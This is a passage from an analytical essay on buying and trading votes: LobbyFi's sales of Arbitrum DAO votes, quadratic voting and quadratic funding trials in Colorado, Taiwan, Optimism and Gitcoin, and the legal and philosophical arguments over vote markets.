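LobbyFi sets the prices and decides which proposals to include. It says it leaves out those that might harm the DAO. When a proposal would benefit an identifiable person or group, it usually charges about 1% of the expected gain.

The market is small and depends on very few people. Colebrander and Nave found that 122 accounts had delegated tokens to LobbyFi, but one account provided more than 92% of the votes. If LobbyFi had sold its block at the fixed price for every proposal in the first quarter of 2025, it would have collected 81 ETH. It actually collected 5.2 ETH, which gave token owners a return of about 0.2% for the quarter.

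### A committee seat for 5 ETH

In April 2025 the Arbitrum DAO elected three people from 12 candidates to a committee that would oversee a new organisation. LobbyFi's *OpCo*, a post on the DAO's forum, calculated what a seat was worth:

- pay of 7,500 dollars a month for a year, or about 47 ETH
- a bonus of 100,000 ARB, or about 19 ETH.

The total was about 66 ETH, or $126,000 at the exchange rate LobbyFi used. LobbyFi offered its votes at a fixed price of 5 ETH, with auction bids starting at 0.5 ETH.

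One user paid the 5 ETH, about 10,000 dollars, and used the 19.3 million votes to support a candidate, Joseph Schiarizzi. The tokens behind those votes were worth more than 6.5 million dollars, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. Schiarizzi said he had not asked for the votes and called vote buying "underpriced and risky".

A candidate who cared only about the pay would profit on average from spending 5 ETH if it raised the chance of winning by more than about 8 percentage points. The threshold should be a little higher, because the winner would have to do a year's work for most of the money.

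The purchase lifted Schiarizzi into the top five, but it failed because only the top three won seats, as one delegate pointed out in *DAO Discussion*, a debate on the forum. It might have succeeded if there had been five seats.

Elections with several candidates are the easiest to influence in this way. More than 80% of votes on a typical yes-or-no proposal go to the same side, so an extra 10% rarely matters. But candidates near the cut-off for a seat may be close together. In an example from Colebrander and Nave, eight candidates compete for five seats, and the fourth has 5.7% of the vote while the sixth has 0.16%. A buyer who gives the sixth candidate a block worth 10% of the total moves that candidate up to fourth.

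A complete takeover would be much harder. Colebrander and Nave estimate that an attacker would need about 200 million votes to pass a harmful proposal. In early 2025 an attacker could have obtained only about 75 million by buying votes and borrowing tokens.

### The Security Council election

The next purchase involved a more powerful body, Arbitrum's Security Council, whose 12 members can make emergency changes to the network if nine of them agree, and can block harmful proposals. In October 2025, during an election for six of the seats, the security firm blockful paid LobbyFi 1.4 ETH (more than $5,000) for votes for itself. It announced the purchase within minutes and said it would resign if it won. In *Governance Security*, blockful called the purchase a stress test and said that the Arbitrum Foundation had earlier considered the risk too low to justify funding research into it.

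Some delegates gave their unused votes to other candidates, which pushed blockful out of the top six, and it did not win a seat.

Delegates disagreed about whether the test had been responsible. Supporters argued that blockful had exposed an existing weakness at little cost. Entropy, a firm that works on Arbitrum's governance, replied that blockful had created the emergency it now wanted to be paid to study. Even if blockful had resigned, a successful purchase would have damaged confidence in the network, and the council would have had to replace a member.

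The result shows that an alert community can defeat a bought block of votes, but blockful made this easy by announcing what it had done. Voters in this election could not change a vote once cast, so a hostile buyer could wait until the last moment, when the other delegates had already voted.

One bought seat could also do only limited damage, because stopping the council from acting in an emergency would require control of four of its 12 members. According to blockful, a guaranteed seat would take about 30 million ARB, worth around 8.5 million dollars, and candidates had to pass an identity check.

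Other DAOs have rules that make last-minute purchases less useful. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 large DAOs in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. Three of them extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the required number of votes late. Another, Lido, allows only votes against a proposal on the last day.

### Whether to ban vote buying

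After the April 2025 election, the Arbitrum Foundation asked delegates whether the DAO should ban services like LobbyFi. Most of those who replied disliked vote buying but opposed a ban. In *DAO Discussion*, a delegate known as JoJo argued that people had always been free to rent out the powers that came with their tokens. Others expected a ban to drive the trade into private deals. LobbyFi's sales were public, so anyone could see that somebody had bought votes and for whom.

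The main argument for restrictions was that people would stop trusting elections. If a candidate won by fewer votes than LobbyFi controlled, nobody would know whether the DAO had chosen the best person. The DAO already required candidates who voted for themselves to give equal support to others. LobbyFi's system could not split its block in the April election, so a candidate who bought its votes could not have followed this rule.

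One group of delegates proposed a cap on the number of votes any voter could give a candidate, for example 10 million. This would have halved the effect of the block that supported Schiarizzi, but a large holder could get around the cap by dividing tokens between several accounts. Many delegates preferred to reward people for delegating to active members, which would give LobbyFi some competition for unused votes.

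AGV, the DAO's fund for investing in games, later proposed letting token holders overturn the results of vote buying in the election of its 2026 council, without restricting vote buying itself. If a candidate won only because of votes from a vote-buying service, no matter who had paid for them, all token holders would decide in a second vote whether to confirm the result. If they refused, the seat would go to the next eligible candidate.

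Under this approach, nobody could take a seat from a popular rival by secretly buying votes for that rival, because a candidate who would have won anyway would not face a second vote. But it works only if the DAO knows which votes were bought, and apparently nothing would stop people from buying votes in the second round too. AGV took no position on whether members should use these services. The DAO had not banned vote buying after the first election, so blockful could buy votes in the second.

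Private vote buying may also become harder to detect. Researchers have built prototypes of Dark DAOs, groups that can buy votes without outsiders seeing the deal. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use in 2024, and Colebrander and Nave found no sign of one in Arbitrum, but a well-hidden one would leave little evidence.

Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, prove that the risk of widespread bribery rises as power in a DAO becomes more evenly spread. Someone with few tokens has little influence on the result and little to lose from a bad one, so they may sell their vote cheaply. Spreading power more evenly, the usual remedy for domination by large holders, could therefore make bribery easier.

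### Paying for votes on Curve and Convex

The busiest trade in DAO votes is over how to divide rewards. Curve is a trading service that relies on people depositing tokens in pools, and it rewards them with new Curve tokens. Members who lock up their Curve tokens vote on how to divide these rewards between the pools. Projects want rewards for the pools that contain their tokens, so they pay members to vote for those pools. Convex collects large numbers of these votes and lets its members decide how to use them, so projects pay Convex's members as well.

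Hidden Hand, a marketplace for such payments, had processed more than 35 million dollars by 2025, according to Colebrander and Nave. Its 19 partners included Balancer and Aura, which are related in a similar way to Curve and Convex. LobbyFi's 5.2 ETH in a quarter is far smaller.

This is probably because the pools share the rewards in proportion to their votes. If members cast 100 million votes to divide 1 million dollars of rewards, a pool with 1 million votes gets 10,000 dollars, or 1 cent per vote, regardless of how the other votes are split. In a yes-or-no decision, the same million votes might be worth nothing. Xefteris and Ziros expected a vote market to work in this kind of power-sharing system. It works well for buyers and sellers, but other members may still lose if the rewards go to pools that are of little use to Curve.

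Projects sometimes pay large sums for a yes-or-no vote too. In April 2022 a thief took about 80 million dollars from a lending service run by Tribe DAO. Its members voted to repay the victims, then narrowly reversed the decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, which had together lost about 21 million dollars, offered members around 10 cents per token to support repayment, more than 9 million dollars in total. In September the members voted to repay everyone. Colebrander and Nave suggest this may have been vote buying in a good cause. The buyers were also protecting their own money, and the members who took the payments approved a repayment several times larger than the payments themselves.

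### How the prices and buyers compare with theory

The table shows what a vote cost as a percentage of the value of the share or token it came from.

| Vote | Price |
|---|---|
| Extra cost of borrowing a share on the record date, 1998–99 | 0.00002% |
| Full cost of borrowing a share for that day | 0.0008% |
| One LobbyFi auction, in which 20.1 million votes sold for 0.0652 ETH | 0.002% |
| Routine shareholder vote, estimated | 0.03% to 0.08% |
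| Arbitrum committee election, April 2025 | 0.15% |
| Offer for Disney votes, 2024 | 0.18% |
| Contested board election, estimated | 0.2% to 0.6% |

Votes are cheap even when the decision is important, as Casella and colleagues' model predicts for large groups. But they can be worth much more to someone who wants control of the company. In early 2024 a bidder for Paramount Global offered 28.58 dollars for each voting share, 33% more than the 21.53 dollars it offered for each non-voting share.

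The low prices at LobbyFi, such as 0.0652 ETH for 20 million votes, probably also reflect a lack of competing buyers. Losing bidders in its auction get their money back, so a rival has nothing to lose by bidding. Dekel and colleagues' model suggests that if several buyers want to win, they should push the price up.

The models' prediction that nearly everyone would offer to sell and one buyer would get a majority has not come true. LobbyFi's block made up between 8% and 15% of the votes cast on Arbitrum proposals in late February and March 2025, and the Disney buyer could have bought only a tiny fraction of the total. Most people who don't use their votes don't sell them either. There are 10 billion ARB tokens, though many belong to the DAO's treasury or can't vote for other reasons. Colebrander and Nave found that owners had delegated only about 364 million of them, and proposals in early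 2025 received between 123 million and 243 million votes.

Low turnout makes a small block of votes more powerful. Fábrega and colleagues give an example in which half of all tokens go unused and ordinary voters support a proposal by two to one, but large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it by voting together. In Arbitrum, 16 delegates controlled about 190 million votes, more than half of all delegated votes, without having to buy any from LobbyFi.

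## Quadratic voting and vote budgets in use

Shareholders and token holders who own more get more votes. Quadratic voting with voice credits instead gives everyone the same budget, and casting v votes on an issue uses v² credits. Politicians, officials and online communities have tried it, mostly for advice rather than final decisions. The main exceptions are blockchain communities, which have used it, or the related rule of quadratic funding, to distribute money.

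### Spending bills in Colorado

Every spring, Colorado's legislators propose far more spending than the state can afford. In 2019 they had $40 million to spend and a backlog of more than 100 bills that would have cost over $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). A year earlier, Chris Hansen, a Democratic state representative, tried giving each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 different bills. This produced what he called a "big blob" of bills with about the same number of votes.

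In 2019 the 41 House Democrats each got 100 credits to spread over 107 bills. A member could use them to cast one vote for each of 100 bills, or ten votes for a single bill. Nobody put all their credits into one bill, and a bill on equal pay for women came first by a wide margin, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*.

The poll was only advisory. Party leaders had a large say in which bills got money, and they funded some that had ranked low, such as an overhaul of sales tax collection. Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, also got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had realised these would go ahead anyway. If so, they were using their credits sensibly, but the ranking partly showed where members thought a vote would make a difference, not just what they cared about most.

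Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead. Senator Rachel Zenzinger thought ranking was simpler and led to a similar outcome. The two methods are hard to compare because members of each chamber knew different bills. Quadratic voting separated the bills better than 15 equal votes had, but Colorado's experience doesn't show that it works better than an ordinary ranking.

The practice still spread. Senate Democrats adopted it in 2021 and Senate Republicans tried it in 2022, according to *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* by RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting and supplied the software. State agencies used it too. A task force on behavioural health considered 19 proposals and found strong support for creating a new agency, which the governor endorsed. The governor's office did not adopt the results of some other polls.

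The poll became more controversial as legislators came to rely on it. In 2022 Senator Kerry Donovan proposed spending $3 million a year on wildfire investigations. The bill passed the Senate unanimously but died in the House without a hearing, and Donovan blamed its low rank in the poll, according to KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022). She also said lobbyists knew when the poll would be held and emailed members just before it.

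By 2023 Colorado Democrats each had 99 credits to rank 140 bills. KUNC's *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023) reports that Hansen said the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass. The correlation doesn't show how much influence the poll had, since bills that most Democrats like would usually pass without it.

Members voted anonymously, which Hansen said protected them from pressure from colleagues. A conservative group and a local resident sued, and in January 2024 the Denver District Court ruled that the anonymous poll broke the state's open meetings law. RadicalxChange had destroyed the individual ballots after adding them up, so voters couldn't find out what their representatives had supported. The court called quadratic voting itself lawful and useful.

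The Democrats could therefore have kept the rule and published the ballots. Instead, in April 2024 they listed their top bills in three categories on an online form and published everyone's answers, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). Among the more expensive bills, five tied for first place in the Senate. This looks like the problem that had led Hansen to quadratic voting.

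### Taiwan's presidential hackathon

Taiwan's government runs a yearly contest, the Presidential Hackathon, in which teams of officials and citizens propose ways to improve public services. Audrey Tang, a government minister who was also on RadicalxChange's board, said the contest introduced quadratic voting because competition had become fiercer.

In September 2026 anyone who verified an email address and a phone number could vote. According to the organisers' voting manual, each person had 99 points and could cast at most 9 votes for one proposal. Casting all 9 used 81 points and left 18 for other proposals.

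The public vote is advisory here as well. It counts towards the social impact score, which makes up 40% of a team's first-round mark, according to the organisers' briefing for the 2026 contest. Judges use these marks to choose 20 teams, and later pick five winners without another public vote.

About 9,500 people voted in 2020, according to that year's official results, and 7,267 took part in 2024. The 2024 results (Presidential Hackathon, 2024) give the number of people who supported each proposal and the number of votes they cast. The last column of the table shows the average number of votes per supporter.

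| Proposal in 2024 | Supporters | Votes | Votes per supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering medicine by drone | 437 | 3,477 | 8.0 |
| Handling disasters | 273 | 2,178 | 8.0 |
| Helping young farmers who return home | 102 | 397 | 3.9 |
| Fighting cigarette litter | 43 | 73 | 1.7 |

Supporters of the two leading proposals cast an average of 8 votes each, close to the maximum of 9. They may have cared a great deal about drones and disasters. But many could equally have been friends or colleagues of the team who had no interest in the other proposals, and so gave up nothing by spending 81 points on one team.

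The drone team later became one of the winners, and the health ministry has since started a drone delivery scheme. Because judges made the final choice, the team might have won without the public vote.

### Dividing a fund at Optimism

Optimism, a blockchain network, gives money to projects that have already proved useful to its users. Selected community members vote on how to divide the money. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) examines the voting rules Optimism has used. The first round used quadratic voting, and each project's share of the fund depended on its share of the votes.

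As in other quadratic votes, two people with different favourite projects gain by each voting for both. Yu and colleagues calculate that if both people split their credits evenly between the two projects, each person's influence rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%.

In the second round, Optimism used the average of the amounts voters chose for each project. In the third and fourth, it used versions of the median. Voters can manipulate these rules too if the rules ignore those who give a project nothing. Suppose three people choose 10, 20 and 30 tokens for a project, so the median is 20. If two opponents each choose a tiny amount instead of leaving the project blank, the median falls to 10. Dropping quadratic voting made the √2 deal less of a concern but did not end the problem of strategic voting.

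### Quadratic funding at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, uses quadratic funding to divide money from foundations and companies between projects such as free software. If a project receives donations of c₁, c₂ and so on, the formula sets its total funding at (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², and the fund pays the difference between that total and the donations. Suppose two projects each raise 100 dollars, one from 100 people who give 1 dollar and the other from 10 people who give 10 dollars. The formula sets their totals at 10,000 and 1,000 dollars, of which 9,900 and 900 would come from the fund. A typical Gitcoin round has 50,000 to 200,000 dollars, so the platform scales the fund's payments to all projects up or down by the same factor to fit. The first project still gets 11 times as much from the fund as the second.

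The case for the formula assumes that donors think only of their own benefit:

1. An extra dollar from a donor who has given c raises the project's funding by (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)/√c dollars.
2. The donor stops giving when that increase is worth exactly 1 dollar to them. At that point, one more dollar of funding is worth √c/(√c₁ + √c₂ + …) to this donor.
3. Added up over all donors, these values come to exactly 1. The last dollar of funding therefore brings the whole group 1 dollar of benefit, and spending any more or less would leave the group worse off.

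*Fair Decisions through Plurality* shows that a project can get more money than it is worth to the group if donors also care about each other. Someone may give to a project because it helps a friend, so the friend's benefit influences two people's donations. With a limited fund, the extra money comes out of other projects' shares.

In one of the paper's examples, one project would benefit two people and another would benefit only one. The second project should get less money, but if the person it benefits has enough friends who donate on their behalf, it gets almost the whole fund.

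The same weakness makes false identities profitable. If someone donates 100 dollars under one name, the project gets nothing from the fund, but if they donate 1 dollar under each of 100 names, the formula assigns it 9,900 dollars before scaling. Gitcoin uses other tools to detect fake accounts, but these can't stop real people from coordinating.

For the paper, Miller, Weyl and Kanich interviewed eight people who had helped run funding rounds without being employed by Gitcoin. Six of them complained that the rule favoured the most popular projects, and some called it a "popularity contest". Donors had little time to compare projects, so they gave to those they knew, and a team could gain more from marketing than from doing better work. One interviewee thought the problem corrected itself over time, because donors stopped supporting projects that failed to deliver. The interviews are good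 evidence of how the rule worked in practice, but they don't show how much money fake or coordinated donors obtained.

### Discounting coordinated support

Miller, Weyl and Kanich designed a different formula that gives less weight to donors who seem to be connected. It compares pairs of groups instead of individuals. For each pair, it separately adds up the donations from people who belong only to the first group and those from people who belong only to the second, then multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The fund contributes the total of these square roots, again before scaling.

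Suppose ten people each give a project 1 dollar, and each belongs to just one group.

| How the ten donors are connected | Original formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| All in one group | 90 | 0 |
| Two groups of five | 90 | 10 |
| No two in the same group | 90 | 90 |

The original formula treats all three cases alike. Under the new one, a project gets money from the fund only if people from different groups support it.

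Gitcoin guesses which donors are friends from the projects they give to. It puts everyone who gives to the same project in a group, and people who give to several projects belong partly to each group. As a result, someone who supports only one project adds nothing to that project's share of the fund. This makes simple fraud less profitable, though a cheat could presumably respond by having fake accounts donate to various projects.

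Between late 2023 and 2025, Gitcoin hosted 38 funding rounds, and 32 of them used the new formula or a mixture of the old and new ones. These rounds gave out about 4 million dollars. All eight interviewees thought the new formula divided the money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. Under the old rule, projects had advertised to attract small donors, which also brought people to the platform. One interviewee pointed out that the new formula penalises people who independently agree on which projects are best.

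Miller, Weyl and Kanich also simulated 25 donors in five groups. The new formula produced at least as much total benefit as the old one at every level of concern for others that they tried. It did well even when group membership poorly predicted who cared about whom. But the simulations had one project and an unlimited fund, so they didn't test how the formula divides a fixed sum between competing projects. The researchers were also evaluating a formula they had invented.

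### Four California propositions

Fund-sharing rules are a long way from a referendum, where each proposal either passes or fails. Casella and Sanchez (2019), in *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, came closer by asking Californians about measures that campaigners were trying to put on the state's 2016 ballot. The four measures would have:

- allowed bilingual teaching in public schools
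- made the police report undocumented immigrants to the federal government
- required teachers to work for five years instead of two before getting tenure
- required public approval of infrastructure projects costing more than 2 billion dollars.

They recruited 647 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and used the answers of 619. Respondents first said how they would vote, then divided 100 points between the measures to show how important each was to them. These points measured the intensity of their preferences.

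About half the sample then used storable votes, with one regular vote on every measure and one bonus vote to add to any measure they liked. The others used a simplified version of quadratic voting, in which they chose one of four packages.

| Measures voted on | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

As in ordinary quadratic voting, people who concentrated on fewer measures had more influence on each but less in total. For every measure that passed, Casella and Sanchez promised 250 dollars to an organisation that supported it, which gave respondents a small reason to take their choices seriously.

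In the survey, both rules produced the same results as majority rule. The immigration measure came closest to a different result, failing by only 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Because a single set of results is weak evidence of how a rule usually performs, Casella and Sanchez simulated 10,000 elections for each rule. For each election they drew respondents at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until they had an electorate as large as the original. Some people appeared several times and others not at all, so close results could change. They repeated this with four assumptions about how people use their votes, including the choices respondents had actually made.

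The first three rows of the table show the averages across these assumptions. The "possible gain" is the difference between deciding every measure by a coin toss and always choosing the side with more points.

| | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Elections with at least one minority win | 35% | 30% |
| Possible gain achieved (majority rule in brackets) | 86% (72%) | 98% (95%) |
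| Elections with a minority win that lowered welfare | 11% | 31% |
| *After adjusting the samples:* | | |
| Elections with at least one minority win | 29% | 38% |
| Possible gain achieved (majority rule in brackets) | 91% (84%) | 98% (91%) |
| Elections with a minority win that lowered welfare | 22% | 17% |

The third and sixth rows count only elections in which a minority won something. Before the adjustment, quadratic voting achieved more of the possible gain but made many more mistakes. Chance strongly affected both results. Although Casella and Sanchez had assigned people to the two rules at random, the groups differed in their views on immigration. In the group that used storable votes, a narrow majority opposed the immigration measure, but the measure's supporters cared more, so a minority win would have been an improvement. In the quadratic voting group, the majority also had more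 points. Majority rule was already close to ideal there, and most changes could only worsen the outcome.

The adjustment gave both groups a similar mix of views on immigration. Quadratic voting still achieved more of the possible gain than storable votes, but it now made fewer mistakes, and both rules improved on majority rule by 7 percentage points. We therefore can't conclude that quadratic voting is more prone to mistakes. The simulations do show that a rule that lets minorities win adds little when majority rule already works well. Casella and Sanchez also found that combining quadratic voting with a regular vote on every measure prevented many of the harmful minority wins and had little effect on the average gain.

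These figures probably overstate how well both rules perform. Everyone had exactly 100 points, so the calculation assumes that all voters have the same total at stake, just as voice credits do. The improvements in average welfare before the adjustment were also not statistically significant.

### Credits and rating scales

Pollsters usually measure strength of feeling with a rating scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Respondents can choose "strongly agree" for every question. Under quadratic voting, someone who spreads 100 credits evenly over ten questions can cast only three votes on each.

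In a large online survey for *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (2017), Quarfoot and colleagues randomly gave people either a rating scale or credits. They concluded that credits gave a clearer picture of the people who felt most strongly. Charlotte Cavaillé, Daniel Chen and Karine Van der Straeten compared the two methods in papers published in 2019 and 2025. *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, by Bassetti, Chen and Dias, summarises this work as finding that credits better identified the issues people cared about most and reduced the noise from people who habitually choose extreme answers.

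That is a good reason for pollsters to use credits to learn each person's priorities. Credits are less helpful for comparing people, since they don't show who cares more overall.

Better information may also make little difference to politicians. In a pilot study in Brisbane, Australia, Bassetti and colleagues surveyed residents on ten policy issues and sent city councillors a summary based on either credits or ratings. They expected councillors who saw the credits to follow residents' wishes more closely, but found no detectable difference between the groups. In both, councillors' support was about 7 points higher where residents' support was 10 points higher. With only about 25 councillors, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Councillors may also have distrusted the survey or voted as their party told them to.

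### Whether people understand the rule

Most users seem to cope with quadratic voting when software does the arithmetic. Some Colorado legislators "had to remind themselves what a square was", according to Hansen, but the program showed them what their votes would cost. State officials practised by voting on their favourite sports teams. Quarfoot and colleagues showed respondents a training video.

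People find it easier to use the software correctly than to use their credits well. Casella and Sanchez simplified quadratic voting because they doubted that people doing quick online tasks would follow the full version. Even so, 40% of respondents put everything on a single measure, and about half of the package choices did not match what the researchers' model predicted from people's points. Once people had chosen a package, though, about four in five used it on the measures they cared about most. Storable votes were simpler, but the model estimated that only 63% of people deliberately used the bonus vote on their top priority.

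The rules worked fairly well despite such mistakes. When Casella and Sanchez assumed that half the voters chose at random, both rules still did better on average than majority rule. Random mistakes on opposite sides tend to cancel out. In the survey, however, opponents of the immigration measure used their bonus votes on it even when they cared less about it than its supporters did, so the side with fewer points stayed ahead.

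### Parties and a binding election

None of these trials was a binding public election in which organised parties had a lot at stake. Colorado's party leaders could ignore the poll, Taiwan's judges made the final decision, and the Californians' decision involved a few hundred dollars. Few people therefore had much reason to look for ways around the rules.

A party would have reason to organise vote trades, because the deal between two voters at Optimism works better with more partners. Suppose a party contains ten groups, each with a different favourite measure, and every member has 100 credits. If members act alone, each casts 10 votes for their own favourite. If they all spend 10 credits on each of the ten measures instead, each casts about 3.2 votes per measure. Ten members, one from each group, then give every measure about 32 votes instead of 10. The party could arrange this by sending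 its supporters a list of recommended votes.

A deal between legislators on how to vote would be hard to enforce under a secret ballot. Under a rule like Colorado's, however, legislators would have to publish their ballots, so colleagues could easily check that they had kept the deal. Published ballots let voters hold representatives to account, but they would also help a party to coordinate.

Whoever writes the ballot could also exploit the fixed budget. If one measure threatens a minority, each member can cast 10 votes against it. If opponents add a second measure that threatens the minority just as much, each member can cast only about 7 votes against each measure. Under majority rule, adding the second measure would not weaken the minority's opposition to the first.

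## Moral and legal arguments about selling votes

Shareholders and token holders can sell their votes openly, but most countries forbid citizens to sell theirs in public elections. In the United States, the federal government and every state ban the practice. Hardly anyone objects to the ban, but the election law scholar Richard Hasen argues in *Vote Buying* (2000) that the usual reasons for it are open to dispute.

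### What the law forbids

The US Voting Rights Act makes it a crime to pay someone for registering or voting, to offer such a payment or to accept one. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of 10,000 dollars. It doesn't matter whether the payer cares how the person votes. According to a 2017 manual from the US Department of Justice, the ban applies whenever a federal candidate is on the ballot, even if the payer only wants to influence the race for county sheriff. The payment can be cash, liquor, food stamps or a chance in a lottery. Free rides to the polls and paid time off are legal because they help people who have already decided to vote. (The ban did not cover Shineman's 25-dollar cards for voters in San Francisco, because that municipal election had no federal candidates.)

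A second, milder law, the U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* (2023), also covers payments for not voting. Buyers and sellers both face up to a year in prison, or up to two if they broke the law willfully.

Some offers are hard to classify as legal or illegal. In 2024 the company behind the game Cards Against Humanity offered money to people who made a plan to vote and posted insults about Donald Trump. Votebeat (2024) reported that experts disagreed about whether this was legal. Elon Musk raised similar questions when he offered people $47 for each swing-state voter they recruited to sign a petition. Federal law allows payment for campaign work, so a prosecutor would have to show that the money was really a reward for registering or voting.

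In Britain, the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it bribery to give a voter money, or get them a public post, so that they will vote or stay at home. The ban covers indirect gifts and gifts made through someone else, according to a reader's comment on John Holbo's Crooked Timber blog post *Selling Votes* (2012).

### A campaign promise or a purchase

Candidates also offer voters money when they promise tax cuts or benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982) dealt with the difference between such promises and bribes. In 1979 Carl Brown, a candidate for county commissioner in Kentucky, promised at a televised press conference to cut the commissioners' $20,000 salaries by $3,000 a year. He withdrew the promise four days later, after learning that it might be illegal, and won by 10,151 votes. A Kentucky court still voided the election, reasoning that Brown had offered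 voters a financial gain because a lower salary would save taxpayers money.

The Supreme Court reversed this decision. It agreed that a state can ban vote buying, and said that no democracy chooses its leaders by "a process of auction or barter". But Brown had made his promise in public, where his opponent could criticise it. The money would have come from public funds, not his own, and all taxpayers would have benefited however they voted. He also had to win the election and get official approval for the cut before anyone could gain.

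The Court saw nothing wrong with voting out of self-interest, as long as the benefit comes through the normal processes of government. It declined to give an exact test for harder cases. A candidate's public promise of a subsidy to a town of 1,000 people has most of the features that protected Brown's promise, but it is much closer to a payment. The Court mentioned that the size of the group that benefits might be one factor.

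### The usual reasons for a ban

Hasen examines three reasons for banning vote buying. The first is equality, since rich people could buy more votes than poor people.

The second objection is about efficiency. If candidates had to buy votes, winning would cost more, and winners might recover the money at the public's expense. Archer, Engelen and Ivanković (2017), in *Effective Vote Markets and the Tyranny of Wealth*, cite Hasen's related point that money spent on beating a political rival can't be put to better use. Hasen's point seems weaker against vote buying than against advertising, because a voter who receives 50 dollars can still spend it on something useful.

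The third reason is that a vote belongs partly to the community and so isn't the voter's to sell. Jeffers (2022), in *Impartiality and democracy*, compares voters with jurors, who may vote as they think right but can't sell their verdict, because society gives them the vote so that they can do justice.

### Freiman's case for a legal market

In *Vote Markets* (2014), the philosopher Christopher Freiman argues that the case for legalising vote sales is much more reasonable than most people think. He asks why a candidate who can win someone's support with 1,000 dollars' worth of subsidies shouldn't be able to win it with 1,000 dollars in cash. He compares vote buying to earmarks and logrolling, which are legal.

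Another philosopher, James Stacey Taylor, replied that logrolling differs from buying votes because legislators all start with the same number of votes, so a rich legislator can't outbid a poor one. Earmarks are also more open than private payments. Freiman answers that anyone who dislikes earmarks should try to abolish political favouritism altogether, and that nobody would then profit from buying votes. However, people could still profit from general laws. A tax cut for everyone with a high income favours no particular person or project, but high earners might pay a lot for the votes to pass it.

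Freiman also argues that a sale benefits both sides, since otherwise they wouldn't agree to it. The sale may hurt other people, but so may an ordinary vote for a bad candidate, which the state allows.

The legal scholar Saul Levmore pointed out that sellers can hurt one another, a problem that Freiman's answer doesn't solve. Because one vote hardly ever decides an election, self-interested voters would sell for a few cents each, even if they would all lose far more when the buyer won. They would do better to refuse as a group, but each would gain by selling before the others did. A few rich buyers can coordinate much more easily than thousands of poor sellers. Levmore concludes that a vote market can produce results that most voters didn't want.

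Freiman argues from liberty that people may already vote selfishly, foolishly or not at all, so they should also be free to sell their votes. Jeffers reports Taylor's objection that lifting a ban wouldn't be enough to create a vote market. The state would have to help set it up, so its defenders have to show that this is worth doing. Jurors may also decide how to vote but may not sell their votes, which suggests that being free to use a vote as one likes doesn't imply a right to sell it.

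Finally, Freiman argues that a market would reflect how strongly people feel, so an intense minority of 49% could buy enough votes to beat a lukewarm majority of 51%. This is the most favourable case for a market. When the two sides care equally on average, the theory predicts that an open market does worse than majority rule in large groups.

### Whether the rich would rule

Freiman accepts that vote buying can make political influence less equal, but says donations and advertising can too. The state could limit how much anyone spends on votes, as many countries do with other campaign spending. Archer and colleagues reply that existing inequality is no reason to add more. We may also have to tolerate some unequal spending on advertising to protect free speech, but it isn't clear that a ban on buying votes threatens anything as important.

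Taylor doesn't support vote markets, but he argues that the right restrictions would stop the rich from dominating them. He imagines a society of 100 people in three classes.

| Class | People | Typical wealth (dollars) | Price of a vote (dollars) | Votes in a package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | 10,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Middle | 60 | 500,000 | 50 | 6 |
| Rich | 10 | 100 million | 10,000 | 1 |

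The price is the same share of wealth in each class, so the poor have no stronger reason to sell than the rich. Buyers must also buy votes in packages that match the make-up of the population, so they can't buy only the cheap ones. Finally, there must be at least two buyers with equal budgets. Since they can all pay the same, sellers would choose between them based on policy, and the buyers would have to offer something that poor voters want.

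Archer and colleagues find that the rich would still dominate. A package costs 10,303 dollars, which is more than a poor person owns. If everyone were willing to sell, one rich person could buy all 100 votes for 103,030 dollars, about 0.1% of their wealth. A rich seller would also receive 10,000 times as much as a poor one for the same vote.

Having two buyers doesn't help the poor if both represent the rich, for example a conservative and a liberal party that disagree about other things. Requiring every party to have the same budget would make it hard for a poor people's party to stand at all. If all 90 poor and middle-class people gave half of what they owned, they would raise 15.15 million dollars, and a single rich person could match that with about 15% of their wealth. (Archer and colleagues put the total at ten times this amount, so their argument is stronger than they realised.)

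A low limit on donations or on parties' budgets would solve this problem, but Archer and colleagues argue that it would also remove most of the benefits Freiman had claimed for a market:

- Fixed prices show only whether a voter values the vote at more or less than a given sum. People who feel strongly could no longer buy votes themselves, and could give only a little to a party that did.
- If sellers choose a party for its policies, parties mostly pay for votes they would have received anyway. They could also buy the votes of people who would have stayed at home, but so could their rivals.
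- The market adds little to voters' freedom if parties can afford only a few votes. If the state pays for the purchases instead, taxpayers have to fund them whether they want to or not.

Archer and colleagues conclude that any vote market will either let the rich dominate or lose most of its advantages. They test only one scheme in detail, so they haven't ruled out a better one. But the problem seems hard to avoid. A market can measure how much people care only if they can spend more when they care more, and rich people can always spend more than poor people who care just as much.

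### Standing as equals

Lippert-Rasmussen (2022) argues in *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* that a vote market could be wrong even if everyone were equally rich. Relational egalitarians care about whether people treat one another as equals, as well as how much each person has.

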